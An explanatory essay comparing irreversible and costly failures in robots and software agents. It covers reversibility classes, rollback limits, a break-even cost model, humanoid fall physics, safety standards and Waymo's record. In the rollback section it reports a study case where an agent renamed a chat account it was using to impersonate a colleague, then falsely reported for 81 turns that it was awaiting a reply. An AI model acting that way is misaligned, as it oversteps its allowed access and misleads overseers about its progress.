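# Irreversible and costly failures: robots compared with software agents

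## What makes a failure irreversible, and what it costs

A robot acts on the world through motors and grippers. A software agent is a language model that acts through tool calls, such as running code, calling a service or sending a message. People who build or buy these systems often hold that a robot needs to be far more reliable than a software agent, because a physical mistake can injure someone and can't be undone, while people can catch a software mistake in review, reverse it or try again. How well this reasoning holds depends on what makes a failure irreversible and how much damage it does.

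A household robot can drop a plate, a self-driving car can hit a pedestrian, and a company's software agent can wire a payment meant for a supplier to the wrong account.

Whether anyone can undo an effect and how large the loss is are separate questions. Nobody can restore the broken plate, so strictly speaking it is as irreversible as the collision, but it costs only a few dollars. The wire transfer is easier to undo, since the receiving bank may return the money, but the sum may be thousands of times larger. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) keeps the two questions separate in its scheme for grading agents' actions, because even an action that someone can remedy may do serious harm before the remedy arrives.

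The failures also differ in detection delay, the time between a failure and its discovery. A breaking plate makes a noise, and a collision is normally obvious within a second. The misdirected payment may go unnoticed until the supplier asks to be paid, and by then the holder of the wrong account may have spent the money. The failures differ, too, in who bears the loss. The robot's owner loses the plate and the company loses the money, and both chose to use the machine that failed, whereas the pedestrian did not.

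A fifth property is whether a safe state exists, meaning a condition in which a machine or program can stop without causing further harm. The robot can usually lower the plate to the counter and wait. A car in the fast lane has no safe state at the instant of a fault, because it has to brake or pull over first and can hit someone on the way. The payment agent can halt harmlessly at any moment before it releases the money, but halting afterwards achieves nothing. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), a founding paper on databases, described "fail-fast" computer modules, which either operate correctly or detect their own failure and do nothing. Doing nothing is a good response for a memory board but a poor one for a car at speed.

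Detection delay matters more for software agents than the idea of a quick retry suggests. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. The median error occurred 18% of the way into the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was on record before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents notice and correct mistakes. It does show that a software error can remain uncorrected for a long time while later steps build on it, even when evidence against it is on record.

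### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The simplest definition of a reversible action comes from classical planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, uses this definition and calls an action reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. This is a yes-or-no test, so it doesn't account for partial remedies such as a refund, an apology or a replacement for a broken plate.

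Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a finer division. They sort an agent's actions by their effect on the outside world:

- A reversible action has an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it and leave everything as it was.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can produce an acceptable result. The agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a booked ticket and pay the fee.
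- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Their examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

A fourth class, called idempotent, covers actions such as reading a file or querying a database. These leave the world unchanged, so there is nothing to undo.

Breaking the plate is compensable if a shop sells another one and irreversible if the plate was an heirloom. The pedestrian's injury is irreversible no matter how much the car's insurer pays. The wire transfer is harder to classify. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve kinds of action by reversibility and consequence. It classes releasing a wire as irreversible, and a trade still inside its cancellation window as partially reversible. Once the window closes, the trade changes class, even though the agent has done nothing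 more.

The sources disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues treat it as compensable. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for software that supervises agents, treats it as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi place any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even where the sender can delete the stored message. All three start from the fact that the recipient may have read the email, but they differ over what counts as an adequate remedy. That depends on the contents. A correction fully repairs an email with the wrong meeting time but does nothing for one that discloses a patient's diagnosis. The right class therefore depends on the circumstances of each action, and a list that gives each tool a single label will sometimes be wrong.

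Exact reversal is also more demanding than an "undo" button suggests. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for it:

1. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever acted must have the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outside party may have seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

An audit log can meet the first condition and fail the other two.

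Even when all three hold, a late repair can destroy newer work. In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the researchers then restored the saved copy. This brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A more careful procedure, which merged the two sets of changes, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. Where both edits touched the same line, it stopped and left the file alone. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created by mistake made the database look exactly as it had before, but also destroyed a row that someone had added in the meantime. These were small tests on artificial files, chosen to probe particular claims about recovery, so they don't measure how often this happens in practice. They do show why a mistake is harder to reverse when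 it goes undetected for a long time, since other people keep changing the same files and databases.

Zhai and colleagues draw a general conclusion from their classes about what follows when an agent's action turns out to be wrong. If the action was reversible, the agent incurs the cost of the inverse, which is usually small. If it was compensable, the agent incurs the cost of compensation, which no algorithm can avoid once the action has happened. If it was irreversible, the user's wishes can no longer be fully satisfied. Zhai and colleagues attribute these costs to the set of available actions, so a better planner or a more capable model cannot reduce them. The proof takes one line per case because each case restates the definition of its class, so the conclusion is not an empirical finding. In practice, a developer who wants to reduce the cost of errors has to change the tools, for example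 by adding a way to cancel an order or by moving the irreversible step to the end of the job. A more capable model helps by making fewer errors, so the model below needs both the rate of failure and the cost of each failure.

### Where rollback stops

Rollback means returning a system to a saved earlier state. Zhai and colleagues distinguish a software agent's epistemic state (its context, beliefs and accumulated information) from the state of the world. Software can always fully restore the epistemic state by cutting the context off at an earlier point, but it can restore the state of the world only partly, depending on what the agent did.

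Engineers dealt with this division long before language models. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2002) describes how groups of cooperating programs recover from a crash. Each program saves its state from time to time as a checkpoint. After a crash, the program restarts from a checkpoint and repeats the lost work. If it had sent a message to another program since that checkpoint, the other program must go back as well, or it would hold a message that the restarted program has no record of sending. This is tolerable as long as every party can go back, but a printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has paid out.

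Suppose a program tells a cash machine to pay out 100 dollars, then crashes and restarts from a checkpoint made before the instruction. The customer has the money, but the program has no record of the payment, so it may pay again or record the wrong balance. To prevent this, the system must make sure, before sending any output, that it can recover the state from which the output is sent. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem. The usual solutions save enough information for recovery before releasing the output, which causes some delay.

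A solution to the output commit problem keeps the system's records consistent with what has happened, but if the program was wrong to pay out the 100 dollars, even a flawless recovery protocol won't bring the money back.

*ACRFence* (2026) points out that agents built on language models have the same problem, and they make it worse. Some older protocols log every unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message, so that after a crash the program can replay the events in the same order and reach the same state. Ordinary services also guard against duplicates by attaching a key to each request, so that a second copy with the same key has no effect. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent writes its request afresh after a restart, and the new wording may not match the old key. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) reports failures both when the software acted before recording the action and when it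 recorded the action first. A crash between the two steps can leave a payment with no record in the first case and a record with no payment in the second.

Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring a checkpoint of the agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, they judged that the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A run they describe from another study shows that an error can also change things outside the agent. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It opened the user administration page of the company chat, renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", and sent its question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would have cleared its false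 belief that it had asked the right person, but it would not have restored the account's original name.

### Control, rather than matter

Physical and digital actions can both be irreversible. Gray divided a computer system's actions into unprotected ones, which need no undoing, protected ones, which the system can and must undo if a transaction fails, and "real" ones, which nobody can undo. His examples of real actions include operating cash dispensers and airplane wings, but also committing a transaction, the purely digital step in which a database declares a change final. After a transaction is committed, the only remedy is another transaction, such as an extra payment to someone who was underpaid, which Gray called a compensating transaction.

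Once cash has been dispensed or a transaction committed, other parties can rely on the result. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* reflects this by defining an effect as irreversible if the software running the agent cannot, on its own, restore the earlier state of the world. Deleting a file from a remote store that the operator does not control is therefore irreversible, but deleting it from the operator's own system is not if there is a recent copy. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a tool for rolling back agents' changes to files and databases, describes the same limit in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, saying that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are more difficult to undo. *Cordon* (2026), a research design for agents, rolls back only local state. It stages other actions, holding each one fully prepared until a check releases it.

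The same test applies to physical actions. A warehouse robot that puts a box on the wrong shelf has made a reversible mistake, because the operator owns the shelf, the box and the robot that will move it back. If the robot puts the box on a customer's lorry, the operator needs the customer's help to get it back. If the robot hits a visitor, the harm is to a person's body, which the operator never controlled.

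Reversing a failure takes an earlier copy to restore, as well as control. Gray told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that undo in a word processor works because the program keeps a journal of the old values, and that a hole drilled in a piece of metal is really hard to undo. The workshop may own the metal and the drill and still have no earlier copy of the metal. This is a real disadvantage of physical work, because software can copy its state before acting and a physical object can't be saved that way. The disadvantage is smaller when objects are cheap and alike, since a new sheet of metal or a new plate can replace the damaged one. Data has the same problem when the only copy is gone.

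Compensation also has limits. In *Jim Gray at IBM*, a short 2008 memoir, Lindsay remarked that real actions can at least be compensated, and joked that the compensation for a missile fired by mistake is to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". The joke is a useful warning about the middle class of actions, because a system can have a compensating entry for every event in its ledger and still leave most of the harm unrepaired.

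### A break-even model

A small calculation shows how these properties combine. Let v be the value of one successful task and p the share of tasks that fail. People or programs catch and undo a share r of the failures, at a cost of c each. Every remaining failure causes a loss L. The expected cost of a failure is then

K = rc + (1 − r)L

and the average gain per task is (1 − p)v − pK. The gain is zero when

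p = v / (v + K)

which is the highest failure rate the operator can tolerate before the system costs more than it brings in.

A failure counts as recovered only if someone notices it in time and can then reverse it, so r depends on both detection and reversibility. A long delay lowers r and raises c. A safe state raises r because it gives the system somewhere to stop before the loss occurs. L is the size of the loss.

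The four cases in the table use invented dollar amounts to show how the formula behaves. They are not estimates for any real system.

| Case | v | r | c | L | K | Highest tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, one task | 10 | 0.999 | 20 | 50,000 | about 70 | about 12.5% |
| Self-driving car, one trip | 5 | 0.999 | 10 | 5,000,000 | about 5,010 | about 0.1% |
| Dish-washing robot, one item | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 20 | about 1.2 | about 46% |
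| Payment agent, one payment | 5 | 0.9 | 20 | 10,000 | about 1,018 | about 0.5% |

A failure here means any error in the task, including errors that a brake, a reviewer or a second attempt corrects. For the car, 0.1% means that a failure occurs on one trip in a thousand, and that one in a thousand of those failures ends in the large loss.

One robot and one software agent can tolerate frequent failure, but the other two systems cannot. For the car and the payment agent, almost all of K comes from (1 − r)L, the average unrecovered loss. The car's worst case is 500 times as expensive as the payment agent's, but under the table's assumptions the share of errors that go unrecovered is 100 times as large for the payment agent, so the two tolerable failure rates differ only by a factor of five.

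The tolerable failure rate is very sensitive to r. If the coding agent recovers 99% of its failures instead of 99.9%, its tolerable failure rate drops from 12.5% to about 1.9%. At 90% recovery it is about 0.2%, which is stricter than the payment agent's. The 12.5% is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about recovery behind it. A payment agent that could recover 99.9% of its errors would have a tolerable failure rate of 14%. The car has less to gain from better recovery, since it would have to recover all but about five failures in a million to match the coding agent.

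L is also an average, and rare disasters can dominate it. Suppose one in a thousand of the dish-washing robot's unrecovered failures scalds a child, at a cost of 500,000 dollars. The average loss rises from 20 to about 520 dollars, and the tolerable failure rate falls from 46% to about 14%.

Break-even is also a low standard, since it compares the machine with doing nothing. If the owner already gets a net value u from some other way of doing the job, the condition becomes p < (v − u)/(v + K). If washing by hand has a net value of $0.80, the robot's maximum acceptable failure rate falls from 46% to about 9%. The table therefore doesn't show that households would accept a robot that fails on almost half the plates.

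Three further omissions matter more. The first is that the formula has no term for ruin. At its break-even rate, the car causes one loss of 5 million dollars in about a million trips, and those trips earn about 5 million dollars. An operator with a large fleet can make up the loss over many trips, but one with a single car and small reserves goes bankrupt if the accident comes in the first year. Earnings from other trips also don't undo the harm to the person the car hits.

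The formula also assumes that failures happen one at a time. An early example in Gray's paper shows how much such an assumption can matter. He calculated that both discs in a mirrored pair would be down at once about every 3,000 years if they failed independently, but added that a more realistic analysis gave 800 years. Copies of one model share the same faults, whether they run in robots or on servers, and a bad update can make thousands of them fail at once. A team that can reverse five mistakes a day cannot reverse a thousand, so r falls when many failures happen together.

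Finally, L should include everyone's losses, but an operator deciding for itself will count only what it expects to pay. If the law or an insurance contract leaves the car's operator to pay $500,000 of the $5 million loss, the operator's break-even failure rate rises from 0.1% to nearly 1%, even though the pedestrian's injuries are just as severe.

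## The case that physical harm sets the bar for robots

Roboticists often have injuries like the pedestrian's in mind when they explain why robots must be so reliable. Andrew Hundt of Carnegie Mellon University told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that autonomous robots introduce risks because they do physical things, and that their reliability "must be extraordinarily high". Brendan Tidd, a roboticist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, told Radcliffe and Green (2026) for the agency's blog that a text model that gives a wrong answer can try again almost instantly, but "you can't immediately recover from an incorrect action the robot takes."

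Neither man claimed that robot mistakes are always permanent. Tidd said the robot can repeat the movement or people can reset the task, but that this is slow and each attempt changes the starting conditions for the next. He was also comparing robots with models that only write text, an easier comparison than with a software agent that can send payments.

In a 2016 interview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that a home robot can't run into the furniture too many times, but "You don't want it to put your cat in the dishwasher even once." In the break-even model, most robot errors have a small loss L. The case for a stricter standard rests on the few errors with a loss so large that almost no failure rate is acceptable.

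### What happens when a humanoid falls

The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes one such failure in detail in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). Brooks is an emeritus professor at MIT, where his research group began building humanoids in 1992. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid firms for investment. But his argument about falling is mostly physics, so readers can check it themselves.

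Human legs are springy. The tendons store energy during one step and return it in the next, and a purely mechanical model with similar legs can walk down a gentle slope without a motor. Current humanoids have stiff legs and powerful electric motors. Most use a version of the zero-moment-point method, which is more than fifty years old, to balance. Sensors in the feet measure the forces from the ground, and the controller moves the body to keep the balance point of those forces inside the footprint. Brooks believes the large companies have added reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to reduce falls.

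When such a robot starts to tip, its motors pump a large amount of energy into the legs to regain balance. If this works, the legs push against the ground and remove the extra energy over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the feet lose their hold on the ground and the energy stays in the metal legs, which swing rapidly through the air and make the fall more dangerous. They hit anyone in the way, and Brooks expects some of the injuries to be severe.

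Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot. He notes that even the companies' own videos don't show people near a walking humanoid unless a big table separates them. In a reply to a reader, he says he was much too close to Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, when it fell a few years earlier, and hasn't dared go near a walking humanoid since. He predicts that nobody will certify humanoids for areas shared with people until someone designs a two-legged robot that is much safer to be near. Brooks doesn't say how often humanoids fall or how often a fall injures someone.

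### How the danger grows with size

Brooks argues that feeling safe next to a half-size humanoid, as he and many others have, doesn't carry over to full-size machines. If every length is multiplied by s, the robot's volume and mass grow by a factor of s³. Since force equals mass times acceleration, the motors need s³ times as much force to accelerate each part equally fast. Brooks concludes that the robot also needs s³ times as much energy, or about 3.4 times as much if it is 50% larger and 8 times if it is twice as large.

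Doubling a robot's size multiplies its mass by 8. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so the energy of a moving limb, such as a swinging leg, also increases by a factor of 8 if the larger robot moves it at the same speed. A standing robot can release up to mgh when it falls, where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of its centre of mass. Doubling the robot's size also doubles h, so the fall releases 16 times as much energy.

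| Quantity | Growth with size | 50% larger | Twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, or energy of a limb at a fixed speed | s³ | 3.4 times | 8 times |
| Energy released by a fall | s⁴ | 5.1 times | 16 times |

For example, suppose a small robot weighs 8 kilograms and its centre of mass is 45 centimetres above the floor. If it falls over, it releases about 35 joules. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs 64 kilograms and has its centre of mass at 90 centimetres. Its fall releases about 565 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from almost six metres.

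The risk of injury also depends on which part of the body the robot hits, how hard the surface is and how much of the energy reaches the person, so neither factor measures it. Designers also don't enlarge every part equally. Brooks points out that a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only as s², so a larger robot may need proportionally thicker legs and end up even heavier than the calculation suggests. Lighter materials and padding would reduce the risk. Still, the calculation shows that a good safety record with small humanoids is weak evidence about large ones.

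### Why switching off the power doesn't help

One reader asked Brooks why a robot couldn't cut its motors when it sensed it was falling. He answered that the limbs would already be moving fast by then, so the danger would remain, "like an axe falling on you". Cutting the power stops the motors from adding energy, but it also removes any chance of regaining balance.

Like the car in the fast lane, a balancing humanoid has no simple safe state. A wheeled robot with a wide base stays upright when its battery dies, whereas a humanoid needs working sensors, a working controller and powered motors just to stand still. The humanoid may be able to kneel or sit down before switching off, but this takes time and needs the same parts that may have failed.

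The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for a new category of industrial mobile robots, those with "actively controlled stability". These robots need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The category includes two-legged and four-legged robots, as well as wheeled robots that balance.

Existing standards left a gap. According to the ISO proposal for the new standard, the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, those for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. The engineering association IEEE (2025) also found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without power.

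In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning consultation had begun. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, said in February 2026 that the aim was to publish it around May 2028. According to ZDNet Korea, she also said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it. Such standards are voluntary, but Franklin pointed out that companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification.

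The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out road vehicles and robots in homes or hospitals, so a humanoid that helps an elderly person out of bed would fall outside the standard even after publication. ISO has a separate standard for service robots, ISO 13482, and a new edition is in the approval phase. The draft also covers only the robot itself, and a planned second part will deal with how companies install and use it.

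The lack of a published ISO standard written for these machines is consistent with Brooks's prediction about certification but doesn't prove it, since one reason for the lack is that the machines are new. A reader who appeared to work on Digit told Brooks that work to extend the industrial standards was under way. The same reader said 24 months was a conservative estimate for a humanoid that could safely work outside a fenced area in industry. Brooks answered that "All future timelines are conservative until they are not." The 24 months end in the autumn of 2027.

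### Proving that a rare failure is rare

If a robot kills or maims someone only very rarely, its maker also has to show that the failure is that rare, and can't do so by testing every situation in advance. Alex Irpan, a robot-learning researcher, quotes the roboticist Benjamin Holson's remark that to robot software the entire physical world is "global mutable state". Programmers use this term for data that any part of a program can change at any time, which makes errors hard to predict. Irpan adds that the same problem affects any software that acts on the real world.

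The alternative is to run the machine and count failures. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to drive for this purpose. They used the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then

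P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

If self-driving cars were exactly as dangerous as the average human driver, λ would be 1.09 per 100 million miles. To have 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than this, the tester needs a distance that such cars would have only a 5% chance of completing without a death:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover this distance.

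The requirement rises with every death, since the tester must then rule out a dangerous fleet that happened to be lucky. Under the same assumptions:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | about 435 million |
| 2 | about 578 million |
| 3 | about 711 million |

Frequent failures are much easier to measure than rare ones. It takes about 300 successes in a row to show that a machine fails on fewer than 1% of its tasks, and about 3 million to show with the same confidence that it fails on fewer than one in a million.

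The formula applies equally to a software agent whose worst failures are rare, but robots are harder to test. An engineer can run many copies of an agent on test data at once, whereas for a robot, in Tidd's words, "One minute of data takes one minute of real time." Real-world tests can also injure people. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital accepted one serious injury per 10 million hours of humanoid work. To show that its robot met this limit, the maker would need about 30 million hours without a serious injury, which would take 1,000 robots working around the clock more than three years. If the hardware or software changed substantially during that time, the earlier hours might no longer count.

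### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation. It drove them in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. About 50 million of these miles came in the last three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures*. At that pace, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about sixteen months.

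Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. It takes the human figures from police reports, excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
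| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, 92% fewer than the 93 expected at the human rate. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions with injuries, at 48%.

Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. In *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano and colleagues applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary of the paper reports 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* also reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

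The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own comparison over about 50 million miles. Its researchers judged which crashes in federal reports an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. They found 1.28 such crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to the company's own figure. Results varied by city, though. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

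The evidence on injuries is therefore strong for city streets in these places, but the human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with a sober and attentive driver. Robotaxis also often travel empty between rides, as Clubic notes, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. This lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving, although it can't explain the fall in pedestrian injuries.

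The record provides much less evidence about deaths. Waymo combines deaths and serious injuries in one category, and its percentages imply about 3 such crashes in 271 million miles, compared with about 58 at the human rate. Even allowing for chance, that is a large reduction, but it doesn't show that deaths alone are also 95% less frequent.

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes in which a Waymo car was present but did not appear to be at fault. In San Francisco, a collision of at least five vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killed one person. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and died after landing in the road. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

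The Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five areas, which leaves two known deaths within the 271.3 million miles. The 95% confidence interval for two deaths over that distance runs from about 0.1 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles. The RAND benchmark of 1.09 lies well inside that interval, so the data are consistent with a fleet that is much safer than average or one that is more dangerous than average.

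Leaving out these two deaths because other drivers caused them would bring the count to zero, but the comparison would be unfair, since the benchmark of 1.09 includes every death on US roads regardless of fault. The benchmark is also imperfect because it covers rural roads and freeways, and because it counts each death once, even if several vehicles were in the crash, while a fleet's record counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. A proper comparison would need the rate at which human-driven cars are in fatal crashes on the same streets, and that rate would be higher than a simple count of deaths per mile. Waymo would still need far more miles to estimate its own death rate with any precision.

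A good safety record on one kind of road is also weak evidence of safety on another. Waymo began driving on freeways in 2025, but its published comparison excludes freeway driving. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

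The state's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, without waiting for someone to be hurt. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working, including in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states, but its cars continued to operate on California's city streets.

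### Whether cars and humanoids are special cases

These examples arguably come from the most dangerous end of robotics, since most robots don't drive in traffic or balance on two legs. An arm behind a closed fence can't reach anyone, and a small wheeled robot has little energy with which to hurt people. One of Brooks's readers wrote that his TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot, needs help at home almost every week, which is a nuisance but not a danger. Brooks considers wheeled robots inherently safer than walking ones, but says getting safety approval for them is still "really hard".

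Supporters of the strict standard can reply that separating robots from people often removes the reason for buying them. Humanoid robot companies promise machines that can work in spaces built for people without modifications. If people have to stay out, Brooks argues, the buyer might as well get a special-purpose machine. Separation is especially impractical in care work, because a robot can't help someone stand up or wash from 3 metres away.

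This reply is convincing for homes and hospitals but weaker for factories. The reader who appeared to work on Digit pointed out that fenced work areas are already accepted in robotics, and that a humanoid can do useful work inside one. So not every robot needs extreme reliability, but robots that work near people, carry enough energy to injure them and can't stop safely at any moment still do. A humanoid that falls while unloading boxes behind a fence may damage itself and spill its load, but the same fall beside a hospital bed could break a patient's hip.

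## The case that most robot mistakes can be corrected

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at UC Berkeley, thinks cars are a poor guide to how safe other robots must be. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he said nobody would put a five-year-old in a car and tell them to drive, or let a teenager learn to drive alone. Most parents would probably let a child try washing the dishes without constant supervision, even though the child might break some.

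Levine argued that in many handling tasks, a robot can correct its mistake, finish the task, and gain an example that helps it avoid the mistake next time. A driver rarely gets this chance, because the mistake may be a crash. He concluded that companies can release robots with a narrow job and widen it as the robots improve, from making coffee to running the coffee shop.

He was answering the objection that household robots will take as long to arrive as self-driving cars did. He didn't claim that handling objects is easier than driving, and he granted that some of it is "very safety-critical". For those cases he relied on common sense, the ability to predict what an action will do without trying it first. For example, a model can now infer what may happen on a floor with a "slippery" sign.

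Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for controlling robots, so he has a commercial interest in early release. Brooks likewise stands to gain commercially from doubts about humanoids.

He made the same comparison in 2026 on The Peterman Pod's *Sergey Levine*, saying that dropping a fragile object is "a lot less bad than having a car hit somebody". He called the safety problems real, but said companies can make them less severe through their choice of tasks, surroundings and hardware. This partly answers Brooks's warning about falling humanoids, since a company can use an arm mounted on a table, which can't fall on anyone.

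Levine also told Patel that physical mistakes are often easier to notice than an AI assistant's. Anyone can see a badly folded T-shirt, whereas a person who receives a wrong answer may never find out. If he is right, people notice many robot errors quickly, which makes them easier to correct.

### How a robot corrects a mistake

Physical Intelligence's robots run on vision-language-action models. These models take in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and produce a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out part of the sequence, takes new images and repeats the process. If a towel slips out of the gripper, the next images show it on the table, and the robot can try to grasp it again. The robot can't undo the slip, so it has to continue from wherever the towel landed.

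A second attempt works only if the model has learned what to do in that position. Developers usually train these models on demonstrations recorded by people operating the robot remotely. In its post *π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence explains why demonstrations alone aren't enough. A small error, such as knocking over an object, puts the robot in a situation slightly different from those in the demonstrations. There it is more likely to make a bigger error, and the errors compound. The company found it fairly easy to get a robot trained this way to succeed half the time, but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

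Its remedy is a training method called Recap, which lets the robot practise. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the procedure:

1. The developers train a general model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task.
2. The robot attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong. This records how to recover from mistakes the robot actually makes.
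3. A second model, the value function, learns from the attempts to estimate how much longer the robot needs to finish.
4. The developers retrain the first model on all the data, good and bad, with a label on each action that shows whether it helped. They can then repeat the process from step 2.

The labels in step 4 have to deal with delayed effects. A robot making espresso may fail to fit the portafilter, the handled cup that holds the coffee, into the machine. The mistake may have happened much earlier, when the robot picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle. Recap finds such mistakes by calculating each action's advantage. Measured in time, this is

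advantage = estimated time left before − estimated time left after − time spent

Suppose the value function estimates that the robot is 100 seconds from finishing when it reaches for the portafilter. Two seconds later, the robot holds the portafilter correctly and the estimate is 95 seconds. The advantage is 100 − 95 − 2 = 3 seconds. If the robot instead grips it at a bad angle and the estimate rises to 130 seconds, the advantage is −32 seconds, even though nothing has visibly failed yet.

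Actions above a threshold get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative". The expert's corrections always get the positive label. When the robot later works without supervision, its instructions include the positive label, so the model produces the kind of action that helped in the past.

### What practice achieved

Amin and colleagues tested Recap on a stationary two-armed robot. They compared the final model with the same model before it had practised on the robot.

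| Task | Condition for success | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | 50% more successes per hour; over 90% success |
| Folding varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | More than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures |
| Making a double espresso | Served within 200 seconds, with no spilled coffee or dropped portafilter | More than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures; over 90% success |
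| Assembling a cardboard box | Folded, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | Twice as many successes per hour; about 90% success at folding and labelling |

In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 practice attempts, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

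The company took all these measurements itself, using human raters to judge the attempts. Amin and colleagues (2026) later published the work in the proceedings of the Robotics: Science and Systems conference.

The success rates also don't measure how often the robot made a mistake. An attempt could still count as a success if the robot missed a grasp, tried again and finished in time. Spilling coffee counted as a failure even if the robot wiped it up perfectly. In box assembly, most failures occurred because the robot ran out of time. This supports Levine's view that many robot failures do little damage, but the researchers chose tasks where serious damage was unlikely.

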